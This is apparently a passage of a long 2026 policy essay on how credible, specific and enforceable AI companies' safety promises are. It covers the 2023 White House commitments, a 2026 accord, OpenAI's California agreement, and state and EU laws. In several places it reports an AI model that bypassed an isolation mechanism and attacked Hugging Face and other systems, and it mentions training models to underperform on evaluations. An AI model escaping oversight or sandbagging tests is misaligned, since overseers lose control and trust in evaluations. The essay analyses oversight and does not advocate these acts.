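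It is hardest to judge whether the delay would have happened anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a generally critical commentary, says that Anthropic sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced by circumstances in ways that are not obvious. Any company with valuable weights has a commercial reason to protect them, and better alignment makes a better product. To that extent the cost is reducible, because Anthropic will recover some of it through a model that is safer to sell. But it will recover this money whether or not it delays another model, so the spending does little to make a promise about the future credible.

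Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic had completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion, less than two weeks before it announced the delay. An unpopular announcement could still have hurt its share price, but not the sum it had already raised. Nolan reports that the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, though rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption may have moved them. But if investors reward a delay, an insincere company might announce one too.

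### OpenAI's postponed listing

Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because, "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment". Berkowitz and Phifer thought this put pressure on Amodei, who had called for a slowdown the same weekend (*OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, 2026). Anthropic still went public in November.

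A company that stays private normally gives up a chance to raise a great deal of money, but OpenAI seems to have given up little. By the end of September, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. Reports in June had suggested that a public offering might value it at $1 trillion.

Outsiders can verify that OpenAI has not listed its shares but not why, and there is a good chance it would have waited even without safety concerns. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, notes that The New York Times had reported in June that the company was leaning towards 2027. A top consideration then was the listing of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, whose shares had risen and then quickly tumbled. Markets were still volatile in September. A company with no interest in safety would have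 had the same reasons to wait, so the delay is almost no evidence that OpenAI is committed to safety.

Altman's argument for staying private is reasonable. He said that OpenAI must be free to act in ways "not obviously in the interest of our business", and public shareholders might well make that harder. But a company that lists its shares also has to tell investors about its risks. Anthropic, for example, warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". By waiting, OpenAI avoids some pressure from investors and some outside scrutiny. Altman later said that the company would list once it could "make confident safety decisions", which leaves the date entirely up to OpenAI.

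### When the sacrifice pays for itself

The main objection to reading any of these acts as costly signals is that the company may gain at least as much as it gives up. A visible sacrifice can improve its reputation, attract recruits and customers, or help it win rules that burden its rivals more (the charge of regulatory capture).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has tried to recruit joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about that practice, and says that those companies then become much more interested in it. Customers or the media sometimes have a similar effect, he says. Because a company can lose money on a decision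 but gain from the reputation it earns, it is difficult for an outsider to tell whether a given sacrifice cost Anthropic anything in the end.

The objection is weaker than it seems, because a company can profit from a promise and still mean it. In Spence's model the sincere company always profits from its signal. It pays 3 to gain 10, and without that profit it would have no selfish reason to send the signal. The signal is good evidence of sincerity when an insincere company would not profit from sending it. An insincere company that gives evaluators real access may attract recruits for a while, but it risks losing them when the evaluators report. If it instead postpones a training run for six weeks, it can enjoy any goodwill that follows without revealing much about itself, so the delay is much weaker evidence of sincerity than access, even if both are equally profitable.

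If Anthropic paces its work partly because that helps it hire good engineers, its conduct is weaker evidence of conscience. That conduct may still be a sound basis for predicting what the company will do, since it has a reason to keep promises it profits from keeping. For a regulator who cares mainly about conduct, this could be more useful than evidence of good character.

But the prediction holds only while the reward lasts, so a regulator needs to know where the reward comes from. Recruits who choose a company for its safety practices will keep rewarding it as long as they care about those practices and can see whether the company follows them. Investors who welcomed a six-week delay might not welcome a delay of a year, or a shorter one that let a rival take the lead.

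Even a costly signal can go out of date, because a company's decision-makers can be replaced and the goals of those who stay can change, especially as great power comes within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Anthropic had no public shareholders when it refused Hegseth's terms in February 2026. It has had them since November, and they may be less willing to lose billions over two contract clauses.

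## Specificity: whether a promise can be checked

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over two contract clauses, and everyone could tell whether Anthropic had given them up. Promises about oversight are rarely that clear. If a company promises "robust" testing, a critic can call the testing feeble and the company can call it robust without either of them lying. Others can penalize a company for breaking its word, or count the breach against its record, only if they can show that it happened.

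### Six questions to put to a promise

A promise is specific to the extent that its wording answers these questions:

1. Who acts?
2. What do they do?
3. What triggers the duty?
4. By when must they do it?
5. What evidence do they publish?
6. Who decides whether they did it?

A promise that includes a number can still be hard to check. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to put 20% of its computing power into research on controlling superintelligent AI, but outsiders cannot check that percentage without seeing how the company uses its computers. Government documents can have the same problem. A US executive order provides for federal review of new frontier models lasting "up to thirty days". Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* points out that nobody has defined when the thirty days start, what would justify an extension, or what happens when the period ends.

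A specific promise is also not necessarily a demanding one. A company that promises to hold a safety meeting every Tuesday at ten has answered most of the six questions but committed only an hour a week. Anthropic's 14-day wait is modest and fairly exact, though somebody still has to decide which models "advance the frontier". The Seoul promise to abandon unsafe models is extremely demanding but much vaguer. Promises that are both demanding and vague deserve particular suspicion, because a company can take credit for the demanding interpretation while meeting only an easier one.

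### The eight commitments of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted these commitments. The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is narrower in places than the fact sheet that announced them.

Outsiders can check three of the eight commitments fairly easily. The companies promised to publish reports on significant new models, covering safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing. They promised to reward outsiders who find flaws, through new prizes or existing bounty programs. They also promised to set up or join a forum for sharing safety practices. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not in it, but their absence did not break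 the promise, which set no deadline and let companies choose a different forum.

The commitment to red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, is harder to check. The companies agreed to develop a testing regime for all major public releases within scope, to draw on independent experts, and to give "significant attention" to five kinds of risk, including biological weapons and models that copy themselves. An outsider might learn whether any independent experts took part, but could hardly show that a company had failed to give these risks significant attention.

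A larger gap, according to Ee and O'Brien, is that the companies did not say how test results would affect the decision to release a model, or whether outside experts would test the version about to be released or an earlier one. A company could therefore discover that its model helps people make a pathogen, release it anyway, and still have kept its promise to test. The companies also did not name an auditor. The journalists O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some commitments called for third-party oversight without any detail about who would provide it.

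In the watermarking commitment, the companies agreed to mark AI-generated audio and images only from systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed". A company that never finishes its watermark therefore never has to mark anything. It would be failing in its duty to develop the watermark, but that duty has no deadline. In its fact sheet, the White House spoke of ensuring that users know when content is AI-generated, but the detailed commitment apparently doesn't cover text, so it would do nothing about machine-written propaganda.

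On security, the companies promised to limit access to unreleased model weights to people who need it for their jobs, and to run a program for detecting insider threats. These measures are concrete, but only people inside the company can see them, and the standard for the program is how the company protects its other valuable secrets.

The remaining two commitments are nearly impossible to break. In one, the companies "commit generally" to empowering their safety teams and advancing research on societal risks. In the other, they agree to support developing AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, which they were presumably going to do anyway.

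A scope clause limits every commitment that mentions particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the clause covers many of the models released since. If it means the date of each new release, the clause covers only models that are more powerful than every rival when they come out, and a company that always stays slightly behind the leader never has to test anything under these commitments.

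When a second group of companies signed up that September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) replaced the industry frontier with each company's own most advanced model as the threshold. The commitments can therefore cover new models from companies behind the frontier. They still exempt a model that is weaker overall than the company's best but better at, for example, designing pathogens.

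### The accord of September 2026

Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on Truth Social. It has one page of text and one page of signatures. Besides Trump, the signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who signed in place of Sam Altman.

Press accounts differ on whether the signers promised anything. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes recommendations that the document "urges" developers to adopt. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the document "mandates" them. The signers closed by writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", so the document is a pledge, though not a legally binding one.

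The pledge has four layers, most of which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes word for word:

- Each company will "implement robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These controls cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and are also meant to ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
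- An internal team will make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and that the company fixes any issues.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the same controls are operating as intended.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee the work, receive reports from everyone involved, and ensure that the company fixes whatever they find.

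The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

Set side by side, the two texts answer the six questions like this:

| Question | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Seven named companies | Six named companies, one of them mainly a chipmaker |
| What do they do? | Clear on reports, bounties and a forum; loose on testing and research | Clear on which bodies to set up; loose on the controls themselves |
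| What triggers it? | A model "overall more powerful" than the frontier | Training and deploying "frontier models" |
| By when? | No deadlines | No deadlines |
| What evidence do they publish? | A report on each significant new model in scope | None; reports go to the board |
| Who decides whether they did it? | Nobody named | An auditor and a board committee, both chosen by the company |

The accord is better than the 2023 commitments on who checks, since in 2023 nobody had that job. It is worse on evidence, because it gives the public nothing to read, although the signers say its four layers will give the public confidence. The 2023 text committed companies to publishing a report, even if they could do so months after releasing the model.

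The accord also contains little that is new. Deutscher notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. An outsider could check whether a company has an internal team and a board committee, but finding both may not show what the accord changed.

### What an auditor could fail a company for

Press reports of the accord do not define "frontier models", "robust", "alignment", "independent" or "issues". The most important phrase for an auditor is "operating as intended", because it sets the standard the auditor applies, and the company decides what is intended. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg similarly said the companies wanted to give people confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend".

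An auditor could fail a company that had no controls for chemical threats, since the accord lists them. An auditor could also fail a company whose controls had broken down. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that the model behind the attack on Hugging Face had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. That mechanism did not operate as intended, and a competent auditor might have found the weakness before the model exploited it.

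An auditor who checks only whether a safeguard is operating as intended could not fail a company for intending too little. Suppose one company builds a filter meant to block 60% of requests for help with chemical weapons, and it blocks 61%. A rival aims for 99% and manages 97%. The auditor would pass the filter that lets through 39 of every 100 dangerous requests and fail the one that lets through 3, which gives companies that expect such audits a reason to set low targets. The auditor could object that a 60% filter isn't "robust", but would have no agreed definition to cite.

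The clause on hacking concerns what models do, but a break-in would not necessarily breach it. Mascellino links the clause to a run of incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. If the companies had promised that their models would not break into other people's systems, a single break-in would be a breach. They promised only to implement controls "to ensure" this, so after a break-in a company can answer that its controls were robust but not perfect.

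Releasing a dangerous model is a less clear case, because the accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. If the company's monitoring correctly shows that a new model is very good at designing pathogens, the monitoring is working as intended. An auditor might argue that the finding is an "issue" the company must remediate, but the company could reply that an issue means a fault in the controls.

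An agreed standard would fix much of this. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with accounting rules, not with what the company intended. Deutscher reports that a startup, AIUC, released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with input from several prominent AI companies. The signers could have adopted that framework or another one, but instead they agreed to meet and work on standards. That leaves the audited companies to write the rules for their own audits.

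### Measuring vagueness in climate promises

Vague wording would matter less if companies that made vague promises behaved as well as those that made precise ones. Researchers have tested whether they do using climate promises, where there are thousands of documents and a measurable outcome.

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, used a language model called ClimateBERT, trained on about two million paragraphs of climate-related news, research abstracts and company reports. They applied it to 14,584 annual reports for the years 2010 to 2020, from the roughly 1,500 large companies in the MSCI World stock index. The model picks out climate commitments and classifies each as specific or not. The cheap talk index is then a simple fraction:

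index = non-specific commitments / all commitments

A report with 20 commitments, 12 of them non-specific, scores 0.6.

Slides by Bingler and colleagues give the main estimates of cheap talk, with higher scores meaning vaguer promises. Companies that publicly supported the TCFD, a voluntary scheme for disclosing climate risks, scored about 3.5 percentage points higher than comparable companies. Companies that had announced they would set emissions targets for a third party to verify scored about the same as others. Only companies that the investor group Climate Action 100+ had singled out for pressure scored lower, by about 6 points. Companies with more bad environmental news scored higher.

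The evidence for a link to conduct is weaker. Companies with more cheap talk increased their total emissions more from 2017 to 2020, but there was no clear relationship over the whole period from 2010. The slides' unqualified conclusion that "cheap talkers increase emissions more" is stronger than these results allow. The index may have been noisier in the early years because climate commitments were less common then, but a result that appears in only part of the data still deserves less trust.

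The study also compares different companies, and Climate Action 100+ chose which ones to target, so those companies may have been precise for reasons other than its pressure. The index also measures only one part of what economists mean by cheap talk, since a company can make a precise promise without giving anything up. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), a follow-up study, objects that the index does not consider whether a company's claims are consistent with one another or imitate those of other companies. The point about imitation applies to AI too, because six companies that sign the same statement will sound equally committed whatever each of them plans to do.

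Still, the pattern gives some reason to doubt that joining a voluntary scheme will make companies more precise. Checks seem to help when the checker has a standard to apply and some power to enforce it. *Climate disclosure in financial statements*, a study of EU companies, found that climate disclosures inside audited accounts matched the companies' real exposure to climate risk better than the largely voluntary disclosures outside them. The audited disclosures also seemed to crowd out cheap talk. The accord would bring in auditors, but without the accounting rules and enforcers that support financial audits.

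### Why honest companies write vaguely

A company that means to keep its promise may still have good reasons for vague wording.

A specific promise can't cover every case. The 2023 commitments mention weapons, cyberattacks and even models that copy themselves. They don't mention models breaking out of a test and attacking another company, which was important enough to include in the accord three years later. If the promise had been limited to an exact list of dangers, a company could have kept it while ignoring the danger that later occurred.

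The science of testing is also immature. The 2023 White House text describes safety evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry". If nobody knows how to measure whether a model could help a novice build a weapon, a promise to keep the model below an exact level of danger is precise but can't be checked.

Companies can also game exact thresholds. If a company must bring in outside testers for any model that scores above 80% on some biology exam, it can stop training at 79%, or train the model to do badly on that exam. Even if nobody cheats, the threshold goes out of date. A promise in 2023 to test every model more powerful than GPT-4 would have covered only a handful of exceptional models. The same promise today would cover a lot of ordinary ones, and the testers might spend their time on models that nobody is worried about.

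Precise statements are also easier to sue over, as OpenAI is finding in California, and an honest company might worry about being punished for a technicality. But that is a poor excuse for a vague promise about oversight, because vagueness protects the company from being penalized for breaking the promise, and that risk is what would make the promise worth believing.

These reasons justify some of the wording in both texts, including the open-ended "areas like cybersecurity" and, partly, "robust". They justified more in 2023 than in 2026, because by the time of the accord five of its six signers had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks with their own thresholds. Each of the five could have agreed to let an auditor hold it to its published thresholds, which would have required no new science.

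None of the reasons explains the missing dates. A company does not need to know how to measure biological risk, or have a mature science of testing, to say when it will hire an auditor, who will choose the auditor, and whether it will publish the auditor's conclusions.

A more generous explanation for the accord's missing details is that six rivals and a president had to agree on one page. Zuckerberg called it only "a start" and said the idea wasn't that "this is the only thing that we will ever do". That is fair, and the details could still come out of the companies' regular meetings. But the signers set no date for producing them, so nobody will be able to show that they are overdue.

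### Fixing the date, the evidence and the judge

A company can be exact about what it controls and leave the technical threshold open. For example, it could promise to name, by 31 March 2027, an outside evaluator whom it cannot dismiss for two years. Before the company releases any model trained with more computing power than its last flagship, the evaluator would use the best methods then available to decide whether the company's safeguards against biological, chemical and cyber misuse are adequate. The evaluator would publish the verdict, with reasons, at least 14 days before the release, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

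This promise contains no danger threshold at all, and "adequate" is as vague as "robust". The difference is that somebody other than the company interprets the word, in public and by a certain day. On 1 April 2027 anyone could check whether the company had named an evaluator. If a model went on sale without a published verdict, anyone could see that too. When better tests came along, the evaluator could use them without the company having to rewrite its promise. (The trigger could still be gamed, for instance by training a dangerous model with slightly less computing power, so the evaluator should also be able to call in other models.)

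Tech Policy Press recommends something similar for the federal review of new models. Officials could update the criteria as the technology changes, but the review would have a time limit, and the company could release its model if officials missed it. That default makes sense when the government controls the pace, because otherwise officials could block a model by never finishing the review. A company's own promise should have the opposite default, with no release until the evaluator finishes. Otherwise, the company could make the evaluator miss the deadline by handing over the documents slowly.

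When an outside evaluator judges whether a company's measures are adequate, the standard still depends on that evaluator's judgment. A lenient evaluator might find everything adequate, and the company would probably pick a lenient one if it could. But other experts can criticize the evaluator's reasons if they are published, and an evaluator who approves a model that later causes a disaster risks their reputation. An honest company may also fear that an evaluator who is too strict, or just wrong, could delay a product worth billions. That fear is reasonable, and it may be why companies prefer to do the judging themselves.

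## Enforceability: who can punish a broken promise

A company can break a perfectly clear promise in front of an evaluator and still come out ahead if the penalty is small enough.

Enforceability is the chance that someone detects and proves a breach, multiplied by the penalty that follows:

expected penalty = chance of detection × penalty

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise when the expected penalty is greater than the gain from breaking it.

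Suppose a company has promised three months of outside testing before each major release. Skipping the tests would bring forward three months of sales, worth $200 million in profit, and there is one chance in four that anyone could prove it. If the fine is $1 million, the expected penalty is 0.25 × $1 million = $250,000, far less than the profit from skipping the tests. The fine would have to exceed $800 million to make keeping the promise more profitable. If evaluators inside the company raised the chance of detection to 80%, a fine of just over $250 million would be enough. But better detection can't make up for a very small fine, since a $1 million fine would leave the company $199 million ahead even if detection were certain.

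Real executives don't reason quite like this. Many obey the law because it is the law, and a court case brings legal fees and bad publicity on top of any fine. But no realistic fine would deter a company that expects its next model to win the whole market. A court order stopping the release might, because it would take away the gain.

### Public opinion and staff

The public is the weakest enforcer. Customers can leave and recruits can go elsewhere, but most of them never see how a company tests its models, so they can act only on what reaches the press. Customers may even welcome a broken promise if it gets them a better model sooner.

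Employees see far more than outsiders do, and they can resign or report what they know. But they don't always use that power to enforce a promise. OpenAI's board existed to hold the company to its mission. When it dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, which helped reverse the decision within days.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, bars companies from punishing certain employees for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", in the text reproduced by AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer outside the safety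 teams can still rely on an older California law when reporting a breach of SB 53, but that law helps less when the engineer sees a danger that breaks no law.

### A voluntary code without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program was a test of whether companies keep a shared promise when only their reputation is at stake. The industry's American trade association created the program after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members had to accept the program's codes on pollution and safety, but the association did not expel companies that ignored them.

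King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. They used emissions that some 3,600 plants, owned by roughly 1,500 companies, had reported to the US government from 1987 to 1996. They compared each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those expected from a plant of its size and type. Companies that joined the program tended to be dirtier than those that did not, and they then improved no faster than non-members, and on some estimates more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can join for the good reputation and change little.

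Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison is not an experiment, but later work found a similar result for pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the program. Their companion study of accidents, however, found that membership cut accidents by more than half. One plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the member's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI companies may need little outside pressure to keep a promise to protect their model weights from theft, but much more to keep a promise to delay a profitable release.

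The association later required members to be certified by outside auditors. Studies of other programs suggest that outside audits can help. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, found that American plants certified under ISO 14001, an environmental standard that involves such audits, reduced their emissions more than comparable plants did.

Who hires the auditor matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.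 Under the White House accord, each company chooses its own auditor, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

### Boards and company charters

A board can read internal documents, dismiss the chief executive and stop a release, so it has more power to enforce a promise than any outsider. But directors usually answer to shareholders, which gives them less reason than outsiders to use that power.

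Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, companies whose charters commit them to a public purpose as well as to profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) can sue directors for neglecting that purpose. Members of the public cannot sue, so enforcement depends on shareholders, who may profit from the neglect.

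### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to block its plan to restructure. Delaware's review alone took more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The two states used their leverage over the plan to obtain 20 concessions, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring. The coalition nevertheless thought the final terms were a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal.

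The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, left the nonprofit in control of a new company. The terms that bear most on oversight are these:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release, even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds.
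- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board. Within a year, at least one more director must do the same.
- The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.
- Senior managers must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change in the company's mission or control.

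Under the memorandum, either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement alone. The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking it. A judge could order OpenAI to comply, and the Attorney General might reopen his decision on the restructuring if OpenAI had given him false information. But undoing the restructuring of a company worth over a trillion dollars would be so drastic that OpenAI has little reason to fear it over a missed meeting or a late report.

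The agreement's first-year results were mixed. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). That is the best evidence that the agreement preserved some real oversight, though the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff to help its part-time directors oversee the company.

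The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test. By 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity by its agents to the evaluation but advised that stopping it was not required. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. The directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions like these. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the safety committee about them, or whether the committee did anything.

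The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the restructuring published after the first year, gives a verdict on each subject. On nonprofit control, its verdict is that OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". OpenAI had appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second nonprofit-only director on 9 September 2026, some weeks before the deadline. The other nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. This verdict seems fair, since the memorandum asked for one more separate director and OpenAI supplied one. (The memorandum actually calls for a "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which might mean someone already there in October 2025, but the critics accept Christiano.)

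The critics judge OpenAI more harshly on safety, but the agreement doesn't cover as much of this criticism. They criticise OpenAI for dropping safety from its mission statement and dissolving four safety teams over roughly two years. Both may be bad signs, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to keep those teams, and it adopts the mission as it stood when OpenAI restructured. The critics also write that the nonprofit must properly staff its safety committee, but the memorandum obliges the company to provide whatever staff and resources the nonprofit "reasonably requires", and lets the nonprofit's board settle any disagreement. If that board, made up mostly of the company's own directors, asks for nothing, the company probably hasn't broken any term.

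OpenAI could satisfy the clause on the extra director with one appointment, which anyone could verify. The promise that directors would ignore profit when allowing a test to continue was more valuable, but it is much harder to establish whether they kept it.

### Laws against deceiving the public

Consumer-protection law can give a voluntary statement legal consequences. Officials can act against a company that falsely tells the public it tests its models safely, if people rely on that claim. Officials can also demand internal documents, which customers and critics can't.

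The Federal Trade Commission enforces a national ban on deceptive business practices. For a first offence it usually obtains an order rather than a fine, and it can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. On 14 October 2026 the commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards, according to the critics' report card. Under California's unfair competition law, the state can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If a court treated each of a million misled subscribers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

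These laws cover claims about what a company does now better than promises about what it will do. If a company says "We monitor every test" while some tests go unmonitored, the statement is false when the company makes it. But a company that sincerely promises "We will pause if our model becomes dangerous" may later change its mind without having deceived anyone.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, relies on claims of the first kind. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI gave assurances of strict control while knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment, and that its agents compromised the company's own systems and attacked foreign government databases holding health information. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices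 and give up any profits from the risky ones. Such an order could matter more than a fine because it would also take away what the company gained.

OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. If other companies made similar assurances and had similar incidents, that is a reason to investigate them too, but it doesn't make OpenAI's assurances true.

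The suit also shows how hard it can be to detect a broken promise, even for a state with legal powers. Bonta served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI had agreed a year earlier to hold quarterly meetings with his office, but the memorandum does not require it to report each safety incident.

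### Investors and securities law

Since Anthropic listed its shares, its investors have had stronger rights than its customers. People who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement, the disclosure document for the sale, contained a materially false claim, and they don't have to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive. Anthropic raised $81 billion, so if a false claim about safety came to light and the shares fell 10% below the offering price as a result, those investors could seek roughly $8 billion.

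The general ban on securities fraud is the main legal tool for challenging what Amodei writes in an essay or says in an interview. Investors or the Securities and Exchange Commission must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. The ban also covers private share sales, so staying unlisted does not exempt OpenAI.

Vague promises are weak evidence in investor lawsuits. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by investors in Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code after promoting it. The court held that the code was aspirational, so publishing it did not amount to claiming that everyone obeyed it. A company that publishes "commitments to safety" could try the same defence.

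A more basic limit is that securities law protects people who lose money on their shares. In the earlier example, the company skips its tests and earns an extra $200 million. If nothing goes wrong, its shares may rise, and investors have no loss to sue over. Investors can enforce the promise effectively only after an accident or a scandal, when the public may already have suffered much more than investors have.

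### When a published framework becomes law

Statutes can bind a company to its own safety framework without anyone having to prove that it misled customers or investors. California did this first with SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risks and comply with it. These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed up to $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

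New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks from 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk). The state's Attorney General can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original figures were $10 million and $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). New York has also given its Department of Financial Services power to write and enforce rules, so officials may be able to fill gaps without a new law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law.

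The EU enforces such promises less directly. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most powerful general-purpose models, and the code of practice gives them a recognised way to show that they do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signers promise to write and follow a safety framework, but the code is voluntary, and the European Commission can fine companies for breaching the Act but not merely for breaking the code. Still, a signer that ignores its framework loses its easiest way to prove compliance, and the Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A promise itself becomes binding only if the company offers it during proceedings and the Commission accepts it in a formal decision.

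The last row below applies the example's one-in-four chance of detection. For Europe it assumes that the company has worldwide revenue of $40 billion.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| When must a company follow its own framework? | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Indirectly, through the AI Act; directly only after a formal decision |
| Who enforces it? | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | European Commission, with power to fine since August 2026 |
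| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Expected penalty in the example | $250,000 | $250,000, then $750,000 | $300 million |

Only the European fine could exceed the $200 million gain, and only if the Commission imposed close to the maximum. The American penalties could rise if a court counted each day or each skipped test as a separate violation, but it would take hundreds of violations for the total to exceed the gain.

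California's first dispute under SB 53 was about the wording of a company's own safety framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law because its Preparedness Framework seemed to require special safeguards against misbehaviour by any model with that rating. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called its wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. A company that both writes and interprets its own legal duties has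 a considerable advantage over the state.

The attack on Hugging Face exposed another gap. SB 53 requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm generally counts only when it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, under narrower conditions. California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). When Bonta did sue, he used the unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are both much older than SB 53.

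### Teaching companies to promise less

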